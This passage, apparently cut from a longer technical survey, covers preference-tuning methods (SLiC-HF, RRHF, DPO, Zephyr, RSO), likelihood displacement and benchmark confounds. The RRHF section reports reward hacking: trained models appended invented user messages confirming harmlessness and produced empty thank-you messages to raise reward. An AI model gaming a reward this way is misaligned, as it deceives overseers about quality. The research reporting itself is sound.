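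Zhao and colleagues then calibrated the model on these pairs with the SLiC-HF loss. They tried both the human-written reference and the tournament winner as the regularization target.

Sampling and ranking happen once, before calibration starts. The SFT model can therefore generate summaries for the whole training set in parallel, and only the model being trained has to be in memory during calibration. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, needs new samples after every update and keeps four models in memory.

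### Win rates for the two variants

SLiC-HF-direct applies the same loss to the human-labelled pairs, which makes it almost as simple as fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by win rate, the percentage of validation posts for which the 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the trained model's summary above the human-written reference. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries. Ranges in the table cover the two regularization targets.

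| Training | Labeller | Average words | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model, no further training | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Fine-tuning on human-preferred summaries | People | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | Reward model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | Ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | People | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF sample-and-rank | Reward model | 38.4–38.6 | 82.42–83.52% |
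| SLiC-HF sample-and-rank | Ranking model | 37.5–38.0 | 85.51–86.21% |

The loss made far more difference than the source of the candidates. With the same samples and labeller, replacing fine-tuning with the SLiC-HF loss added about 20 points, while sample-and-rank with the ranking model beat direct training by only about 3 points. Neither regularization target was consistently better, so the method doesn't need human-written references at this stage.

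With ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between the two sources is much wider, at 12 to 14 points. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model to copy the preferred summary, which in the human data may only have beaten a very bad one. With the rank loss, the model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected summaries, so a mediocre summary that beat a worse one is still useful.

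### Growing length under direct training

Direct training was less stable than its win rate suggests. The calibration loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length, whereas sample-and-rank converged reliably. To get a usable model from direct training, Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, whose summaries had grown only moderately longer. The 82.92% win rate for direct training therefore still depended on a ranking model to decide when to stop.

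Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is out-of-distribution text, meaning summaries by other models that the SFT model would be unlikely to write, but they ran no experiment to test this. The hypothesis is plausible because the model can lower the loss by separating two summaries it would almost never produce, which gives little control over the summaries it does produce.

But the labellers' preferences could also explain some of it. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the improvement from human feedback at their largest model size. Summaries from every SLiC-HF variant also got longer, from 24 words to between 37 and 41. Under sample-and-rank, both summaries in a pair come from an SFT model that writes briefly, so the pairs contain few very long examples to imitate. The human-labelled pairs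 include summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning, which write longer ones. Repeating direct training on pairs of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

### What else changed along with the source

The 3-point lead for sample-and-rank is weak evidence that a model's own candidates are better, because the labeller and the amount of data also changed, and either change could account for the lead. The number of posts rose from about 21,000 to 117,000, and the number of available pairs rose from about 64,000 to as many as 819,000 (seven per post).

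Another problem is that the ranking model that labelled the pairs also computed the win rates, so a policy that learned its quirks would score well whether or not people liked the summaries. Direct training benefits less from this because its labels came from people, but the ranking model was trained on the same labels and was also used to choose the checkpoint.

The rows with the reward model use the SFT model's own samples, the larger set of posts and the larger number of pairs, but their labels come from a model other than the judge. Their win rates of 82.42% and 83.52% fall on either side of the 82.92% for direct training. The lead appears only when the ranking model supplies the labels, so on this evidence it comes from the labeller or the judge, not the candidates.

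Human ratings provide some evidence that the ranking model's labels were better. In separate tests against OpenAI's model trained with reinforcement learning, raters preferred the SLiC-HF model with ranking labels 66% of the time and the one with reward-model labels 56% of the time. Only the first result was statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer than OpenAI's in both tests, and at equal lengths the two methods did about equally well.

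In the main human evaluation, raters saw four summaries for each of 100 posts. They chose the sample-and-rank model's summary 73% of the time, compared with 13% for the reference and 5% each for the SFT model and the model fine-tuned on its best samples. This strongly supports the method, but Zhao and colleagues left the direct variant out of the evaluation. Liu and colleagues later included it in a three-way test with the DPO loss. On the same Reddit task, raters preferred direct training to SFT-sampled pairs by 21% to 10%.

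A fairer test would take little extra work. The ranking model could relabel the human-labelled pairs, and the SFT model could write an equal number of new pairs for the same posts. Neither paper reports this comparison, in which the labeller, posts and number of pairs would match and only the candidates would differ.

### Sixty-four candidates in place of eight

Zhao and colleagues gained little from sampling more candidates to find a better winner. When they raised the number per post from 8 to 64, the win rate rose from 86.21% to 86.41%, and the average summary grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words. Using an 11-billion-parameter model to write the summaries helped far more, raising the win rate to 96.10% with only eight candidates.

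Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of candidates separately from that of the tournament. They trained with the DPO loss on either a full tournament or only its first round, and added a second judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, which was not used for the labelling. Both columns give win rates against the reference summaries.

| Candidates from the SFT model | Pairs per post | Win rate, labelling model | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
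| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, first round only | 4 | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8, full tournament | 7 | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64, first round only | 32 | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64, full tournament | 63 | 91.14% | 71.08% |

With eight candidates, the tournament gained 2 points when scored by the model that ran it and nothing when scored by the outside judge. This kind of inflation makes SLiC-HF's own win rates hard to trust. With 64 candidates, the tournament gained about 2 points when scored by the outside judge too. The tournament may help because its later rounds match strong candidates against each other, but the full tournament also supplies almost twice as many pairs.

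### RRHF and mixed sources

RRHF appeared a month before SLiC-HF and treats the source of the candidates as a free choice. In *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a response can come from the model in training, another model or a person. A reward model scores all the responses to a prompt, and the policy learns to put them in the same order. For the policy's own score, RRHF uses the average log-probability per token:

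p(y) = log P(y | x) / |y|

For every pair in which y+ has the higher reward, RRHF's ranking loss adds max(0, p(y−) − p(y+)), where p is a response's average log-probability per token. This is close to BRIO's contrastive loss but has no margin. Suppose a good 20-token reply has a total log-probability of −30 and a bad 10-token reply has −12. Their averages are −1.5 and −1.2, so the loss is 0.3. SLiC-HF compares the totals, so its loss would be 19 with a margin of 1. RRHF also adds ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-reward response. Yuan and colleagues weighted the two losses equally because the larger ranking weights that had worked for BRIO made their results worse.

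The RRHF experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each conversation has one preferred and one rejected reply. For each prompt, most runs ranked these two replies and four from the starting model. The main starting model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. Alpaca scored −1.18 before RRHF training.

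| Replies ranked for each prompt | Average training reply | Best training reply | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset's two only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's four only, diverse beam search | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Dataset's two and Alpaca's four, beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Dataset's two and Alpaca's four, diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Dataset's two and Alpaca's four, random sampling | – | – | −0.96 |
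| Second round, four new replies from the trained model | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round, same procedure | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Yuan and colleagues write that diverse beam search worked best for Alpaca among the methods that sample before training, but they report a higher figure for random sampling. Three runs with diverse beam search gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so its lead over plain beam search is noise, while random sampling is a little above that range. They call the random sampling top-p (nucleus) sampling, but they set the threshold to 1.0, which keeps every token, so it is plain sampling at temperature 0.8.

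The first two rows compare sources more cleanly than SLiC-HF does, because the prompts and the reward model stay the same. Training on Alpaca's own replies worked much better than training on the dataset's replies alone, which made the model worse. The comparison is still not fully controlled, because Alpaca's four replies per prompt give six pairs while the dataset's two give only one, and Alpaca's replies were also better on average.

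The second difference seems to matter most. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning and scored −1.89. Trained on the dataset's two replies alone, it reached −1.31, the same as Alpaca. Adding four of LLaMA's own replies made no clear difference, giving −1.27 with beam search and −1.34 with diverse beam search. Adding the model's own replies did help Alpaca, which already wrote better replies than the dataset contained, so the benefit seems to depend on the quality of the replies rather than on the model having written them itself.

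Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that RRHF teaches a model to match the best reply in its training data for each prompt. In the first four rows, the trained model's average reward is within 0.07 of the average reward of the best replies. The gap widens in later rounds, partly because the models had learned to raise their reward by following an answer with an invented user message confirming that the answer was harmless. Yuan and colleagues cut this text off before scoring the final models but left it in the training replies.

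Sampling new replies from the current policy every 32 training steps made the reward hacking worse. The reward rose to 0.34, but the model was producing friendly, empty messages of thanks. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the reward to −0.86, which was still better than any run that sampled in advance, but this required a reference model and about 30 hours of training instead of 4 to 6. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* classifies RRHF as an online method, although these runs are the only part of its main experiments that samples during training.

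All of these rewards come from the model that also ranked the training replies, so they have the same weakness as SLiC-HF's win rates. The human evaluation was small and mostly compared RRHF with other methods. In 100 comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. The only test of a sampling choice compared the first-round model with the second-round model, which won 10 comparisons and tied 90.

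Yuan and colleagues also trained a chatbot, Wombat, mostly on other models' replies. For each of about 46,000 prompts, ChatGPT ranked two of its own replies and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored a total of 612 points, against 574 for a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. Training on rankings of other models' replies can therefore work better than imitating them, at least on this small test. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version of Wombat only on its own replies, so the experiment doesn't compare sources of replies.

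### OffSeeker and one-time sampling in 2026

Researchers still draw candidates from the SFT model only once when each candidate is expensive. *OffSeeker* trains an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, so each candidate is a whole research attempt, including searches, page visits and reasoning. In the project's trial of online reinforcement learning, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

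Another language model scores the SFT agent's attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best with the two worst avoids the close matches of a tournament's later rounds, and every pair has a clear winner as long as the scores are right. The paper counts zero searches for training, but this excludes the searches needed to produce the attempts.

DPO on the roughly 21,000 resulting pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Its score rose from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and from 24.2 to 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, which tests persistent web searching. These gains show that a single batch of the agent's own attempts is useful. *OffSeeker* tested no other source of candidates, so the results don't show whether such a batch works better than attempts by a stronger agent.

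The paper argues that agents like OffSeeker don't need online reinforcement learning, but its comparison with other systems is less clear. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 7 to 16 points on four benchmarks, including from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp. DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent closer to OffSeeker's size, gained at most 3 points from reinforcement learning and lost 0.6 points on the Chinese BrowseComp.

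## Direct preference optimization on fixed pairs

DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs without generating new responses, regardless of who or what wrote the existing ones. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from a reinforcement learning objective that requires sampling responses from the policy during training. Their derivation removes that requirement, but only under assumptions that real preference data rarely meet.

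### From reward maximization to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model r(x, y) on human comparisons, then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average over responses y from π of [r(x, y) − β Δ(y)]

where Δ(y) is, as before, the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. The average of Δ over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving.

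If the policy can be any distribution at all, this problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is the solution because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, and that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up 2.7 times as probable at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.1.

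Nobody can add up Z(x) for a real language model, because there are too many possible responses. But solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β Δ*(y) + β log Z(x)

where Δ* is the change under the optimal policy π*. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, uses only that difference. It gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), which becomes

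P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β Δ*(y₁) − β Δ*(y₂))

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, with the policy in training substituted for the unknown π*. The quantity β Δ(y) acts as the policy's implicit reward for a response, so DPO does not require training a separate reward model.

The first formula averages over the policy's own responses, while the last applies to any two responses. But *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher expected reward.

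### When the source of the pairs would not matter

In the ideal case, the source of the pairs affects only how often each comparison appears in the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) write DPO's objective as a sum over pairs of responses. Each term is the number of times that pair appears in the data, multiplied by the mismatch between the true win rate and the win rate that the policy implies. If one policy can match every true win rate, every term is zero for that policy, and the counts don't matter. Pairs from the SFT model, a stronger model or people would then all lead to the same policy.

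This requires unlimited labels, so that the win rates in the data match the true ones. The human comparisons of Reddit summaries average about three per post, and many datasets have a single pair per prompt, labeled with a winner but no win rate.

It also requires full support, meaning that the comparisons link every response to every other one, directly or through a chain, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues assume the second condition in their proof, and language models satisfy it in principle, since they give even nonsense a tiny probability. But no dataset comes close to linking all possible responses.

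The Bradley–Terry model must also fit the preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. If most pairs in the data are A with B or B with C, DPO will put A on top, but if most are B with C or C with A, it will put B on top.

Finally, the policy must be flexible enough to represent the answer. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show how harmful this can be, using an example of three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third. Raising the probability of the response with reward 2 always lowers the probability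 of the response with reward 3.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1. DPO raises θ to fit them. The proof uses large values of β, but the effect is easier to see at β = 1, where θ ends up near 1. The responses worth 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all comparisons were between the responses worth 2 and 3 instead, θ would end up near −0.5, the probability of the best response would rise to 0.51, and the expected reward would be 2.20. The two cases differ only in which pairs are compared, since both have the same rewards and unlimited, clean labels.

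*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF. When the policy model can represent the optimal policy and the reward model can represent the true reward, both methods reach the same optimum. When only the policy model cannot, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and when only the reward model cannot, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The paper also finds that DPO is less data-efficient than RLHF when data is limited.

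### The data in the original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure as sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model, having people label them, and training on the pairs. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets than collect new ones. For these datasets, they use the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference model if it is available. If it isn't, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that instead, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that generated the data.

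Their three experiments used three different arrangements:

| Task | Writer of the pairs | Reference model | Labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | SFT model | GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews | Sentiment classifier |
| Reddit summaries | People and other models | GPT-J, fine-tuned on human-written summaries | People |
| Dialogue | An unknown large model | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on the chosen replies | People |

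Only the film reviews follow the standard procedure. For the summaries, the paper says the pairs came from "a different, but similarly-trained, SFT model". This understates the difference, because many of those pairs include summaries written by people or generated by models trained with reinforcement learning.

DPO did well in all three tasks. On film reviews, it achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred its output to the human reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. On dialogue, it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen replies. These results show that DPO can work with pairs from elsewhere, but not how much the mismatch lowers performance, because no task was rerun with pairs from a different source.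 Liu and colleagues later made that comparison on the Reddit task.

### Zephyr and pairs from other models

A few months later, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) dropped the standard procedure in *Zephyr*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Different models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

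For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues took the highest-scoring response as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring response, to add variety and make the task harder. The SFT model generated none of the candidates. Wombat, the RRHF chatbot, had been trained on similar data.

All the training took a few hours on 16 GPUs. The final model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. The team also ran shorter versions of the training to separate the effects of the stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

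| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Imitating the best of the other models' responses made the model worse, while DPO on pairs that included those responses improved its MT-Bench score. SLiC-HF showed the same pattern on the human-labelled summaries. The gain on AlpacaEval after one epoch is within the margin of error.

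DPO without any fine-tuning failed, partly because the model never learned the chat format. It kept printing the markers that separate turns. Fine-tuning on another model's conversations may also have made Mistral's outputs more like UltraFeedback's responses, but the team did not measure this.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked essentially every training pair correctly, which normally signals overfitting, but the best model came from three epochs. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which labelled the training pairs and graded both benchmarks, tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output. Zephyr is good evidence that DPO can work on other models' responses, and later researchers found more cases. Tunstall and colleagues did not train a comparison model on Mistral's own responses.

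### Three responses and one comparison

A small example shows what a fixed set of pairs can leave undecided. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data say that A is better than B, and C never appears. The reference model gives A and B the same probability, so the DPO loss depends only on β and the ratio of A to B under the policy. With β = 0.1, several very different policies have the same loss:

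| Policy | A | B | C | A-to-B ratio | DPO loss | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| "Mostly C" | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.9909 | 90 | 0.493 | 1.55 |
| "Half A" | 0.5 | 0.00556 | 0.49444 | 90 | 0.493 | 0.54 |
| "Mostly A" | 0.940 | 0.0104 | 0.0495 | 90 | 0.493 | 0.70 |

The "mostly C" policy produces the preferred response less than 1% of the time. That is fine if C is better than A, but if C is gibberish, the model is ruined and the training loss doesn't show it.

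The KL column shows what was lost in the derivation. The original objective penalizes the "mostly C" policy almost three times as much for drifting as the "half A" policy, and it also counts the reward for C. The DPO loss contains β too, but with only A and B in the data, it can't penalize probability that moves to C. A few comparisons between C and either of the others would fix this. Pairs drawn from this reference model would include some, since 32% of draws would pair C with A or B. Theorems about coverage state this intuition as exact conditions.

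The loss allows the "mostly C" policy, but training may not reach it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the reference model, that would lead to the "mostly A" policy. In a neural network, the scores share parameters, so lowering B's score can also lower A's, and C then gains whatever probability they lose.

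### Xu and colleagues on unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a nearly identical example in a proof in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They claim that any policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be found by PPO. In their counterexample, the reference model never produces the third response, yet a DPO policy can give it a probability of 0.9 and still reach the minimum loss. The KL penalty rules out such a policy for PPO.

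The proof requires the third response to have a reference probability of exactly zero, which contradicts Rafailov and colleagues' assumption and doesn't happen in a real language model. If the response had even a tiny probability, a reward model trained only on the other two could give it an arbitrarily high score, and PPO could also learn to favor it. In practice, PPO's advantage is that it samples responses during training, so if the policy starts producing the third response, the reward model has to score it and the KL penalty applies to it.

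Xu and colleagues then trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses that never appeared in the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also gave rewards that were too high to some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

A realistic test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 expert comparisons labeled for helpfulness and safety. The goal was a model that puts safety first, so the preferred answer was the more helpful one when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The base model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. Models that were not used in training scored the results.

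| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
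| DPO on the model's own answers, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues credit the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data. But fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly, so the smaller mismatch may explain only part of the rise. The runs on the model's own answers also replaced expert labels with a reward model's. One round of this training produced a less safe model than training on the dataset's pairs after removing every pair whose two answers had the same safety label, so on this dataset the choice of pairs mattered at least as much as where the answers came from.

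The most extreme failure was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs and trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on them. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems with ten submissions per problem. After one epoch of DPO, the model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. This fits the "mostly C" policy, although they don't report the probabilities that would confirm it.

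But a mismatched source can't be the whole explanation. An iterative version of DPO, in which the model generated new programs for labelling, solved 3.2%, far below the SFT model, while PPO solved 22.4%. DPO on the dataset's pairs worked well enough on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers in 53 comparisons, preferred the SFT model's in 16 and judged 31 to be ties.

### Likelihood displacement

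Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if these are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier papers had attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to long responses, many training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

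| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Opposite or conflicting tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

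When the model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer.

The geometry of the model explains why. A language model computes a vector for the current position and scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", DPO moves the position's vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first number roughly measures negativity. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, as the loss requires, but both scores have fallen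 and the score of "Yes" has risen, because the subtraction removed the negativity that "No" and "Never" share.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's internal vectors along the chosen response to get h+, and do the same for the rejected response to get h−. The score is

CHES = h+ · h− − h+ · h+

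A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If h+ = (2, 0), a rejected response with h− = (0, 2) gives a score of −4, and one with h− = (2, 1) gives 0. A long rejected response with h− = (4, 0) gives +4, so length alone can raise the score.

They tested the score on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr, by training on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Training on the highest-scoring groups caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring groups made the chosen responses more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor of displacement. Pairs from other models therefore don't always cause displacement, and the CHES score can help find the ones that do.

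In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They had each model generate two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and ran DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts.

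In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model had chosen between them. Training to prefer one refusal to another resembles training to prefer "No" to "Never", and some of the probability the refusals lost went to compliant responses. When the researchers instead used human-labelled responses from a varied group of other models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate didn't fall. The three-response example might lead one to expect the reverse. Sampling from the current model supplies responses that it produces, but a model that responds consistently also supplies pairs that are too similar.

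### What a falling probability means

The chosen responses' probability can fall even when DPO is working correctly. Averaged over samples from the reference model, Δ equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. *From r to Q* (2024) applies this to Rafailov and colleagues' substitute reference model. If that model has learned to imitate the chosen responses, they resemble its samples, so DPO should lower their log-probability on average. In experiments without fine-tuning before DPO, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

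Training on a fixed pair can change the probability of responses outside that pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, it shifts to responses outside the training distribution. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" from earlier work, in which DPO lowers the probability of almost every response and concentrates it on the one the model already favoured most. Changes to other responses can also be helpful. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found in single-step tests that raising the probability of a chosen response also raised that of responses with a similar meaning and barely affected unrelated ones.

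Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general chat training, because DPO has improved many models. Zephyr's good scores after three epochs fit this view, though its developers didn't report the probabilities of chosen responses.

### Remedies

The simplest fix adds a fine-tuning term on the chosen response to the DPO loss, much like the second term in SLiC-HF. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the extra term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Filtering needs no new responses, but here it meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs.

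Other researchers have changed the optimization. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to make up for rewards that the policy can't represent. They report that it consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, so an early check would miss the problem. It proposes a two-level optimization to prevent the decline.

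Displacement remains an active research problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push both responses' probabilities towards zero, and proposes replacing the KL divergence in the original objective. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a "critical issue" and links it to pairs whose responses are too similar or whose labels are ambiguous. Its method looks for small changes to the model that raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, whereas the standard loss does not require both.

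## Statistical rejection sampling of candidates

Pairs drawn once from an SFT model suit the start of training but become less relevant as the policy improves. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) to reduce this problem without drawing new responses during training. RSO starts from the formula for the policy that training should end with, then filters the SFT model's responses so that the remaining ones resemble samples from that policy.

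### Sampling from a policy that nobody has trained

According to the DPO derivation, the optimal policy π* assigns each response its SFT probability times exp(r(x, y) / β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is intractable, so one cannot sample from π* directly.

Statistical rejection sampling gets around this by sampling from an easier distribution, here the SFT model, and discarding some of the results. It needs a number M large enough that M × π_SFT(y | x) is at least π*(y | x) for every response. The sampler draws a response y from the SFT model and accepts it with probability

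π*(y | x) / (M × π_SFT(y | x))

A response y drawn from π_SFT(y | x) is accepted with probability π*(y | x) / (M π_SFT(y | x)), so the chance of drawing and accepting y is π*(y | x) / M. Since M is the same for every response, the accepted responses follow π*. The overall acceptance rate is 1/M, so a smaller M means fewer rejected draws.

The smallest M that works is the largest value of π*/π_SFT, which is exp(r_max / β) / Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward of any response. When we put this into the fraction, Z(x) cancels and the acceptance probability becomes

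exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β)

The filter therefore needs only rewards. It always accepts the best response, and it accepts the others less often the further their rewards fall below r_max.

Suppose the four bicycle summaries have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the sampler accepts each summary and its share of the accepted responses.

| Summary | SFT probability | Reward | Accepted at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.5 | Accepted at β = 5 | Share at β = 5 |
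| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

At β = 0.5, the shares are close to the later policy's shares in the earlier version of this example. If the rewards are right, RSO can supply in advance the comparisons the policy will need later. At β = 5, the shares stay close to the SFT model's probabilities.

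The rewards come from the same kind of pairwise ranking model as in SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues pick a random SFT response to the prompt as a baseline and use the ranking model to estimate the probability p that another response beats it. The reward is log(p / (1 − p)), so a response with a 50% chance of beating the baseline gets 0, and one with an 88% chance gets about 2.

### From 64 candidates to 8

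Nobody knows the highest reward over all possible responses, so RSO uses the highest reward in a pool of 64 SFT samples. The published algorithm then works in passes:

1. Find the highest reward among the candidates still in the pool.
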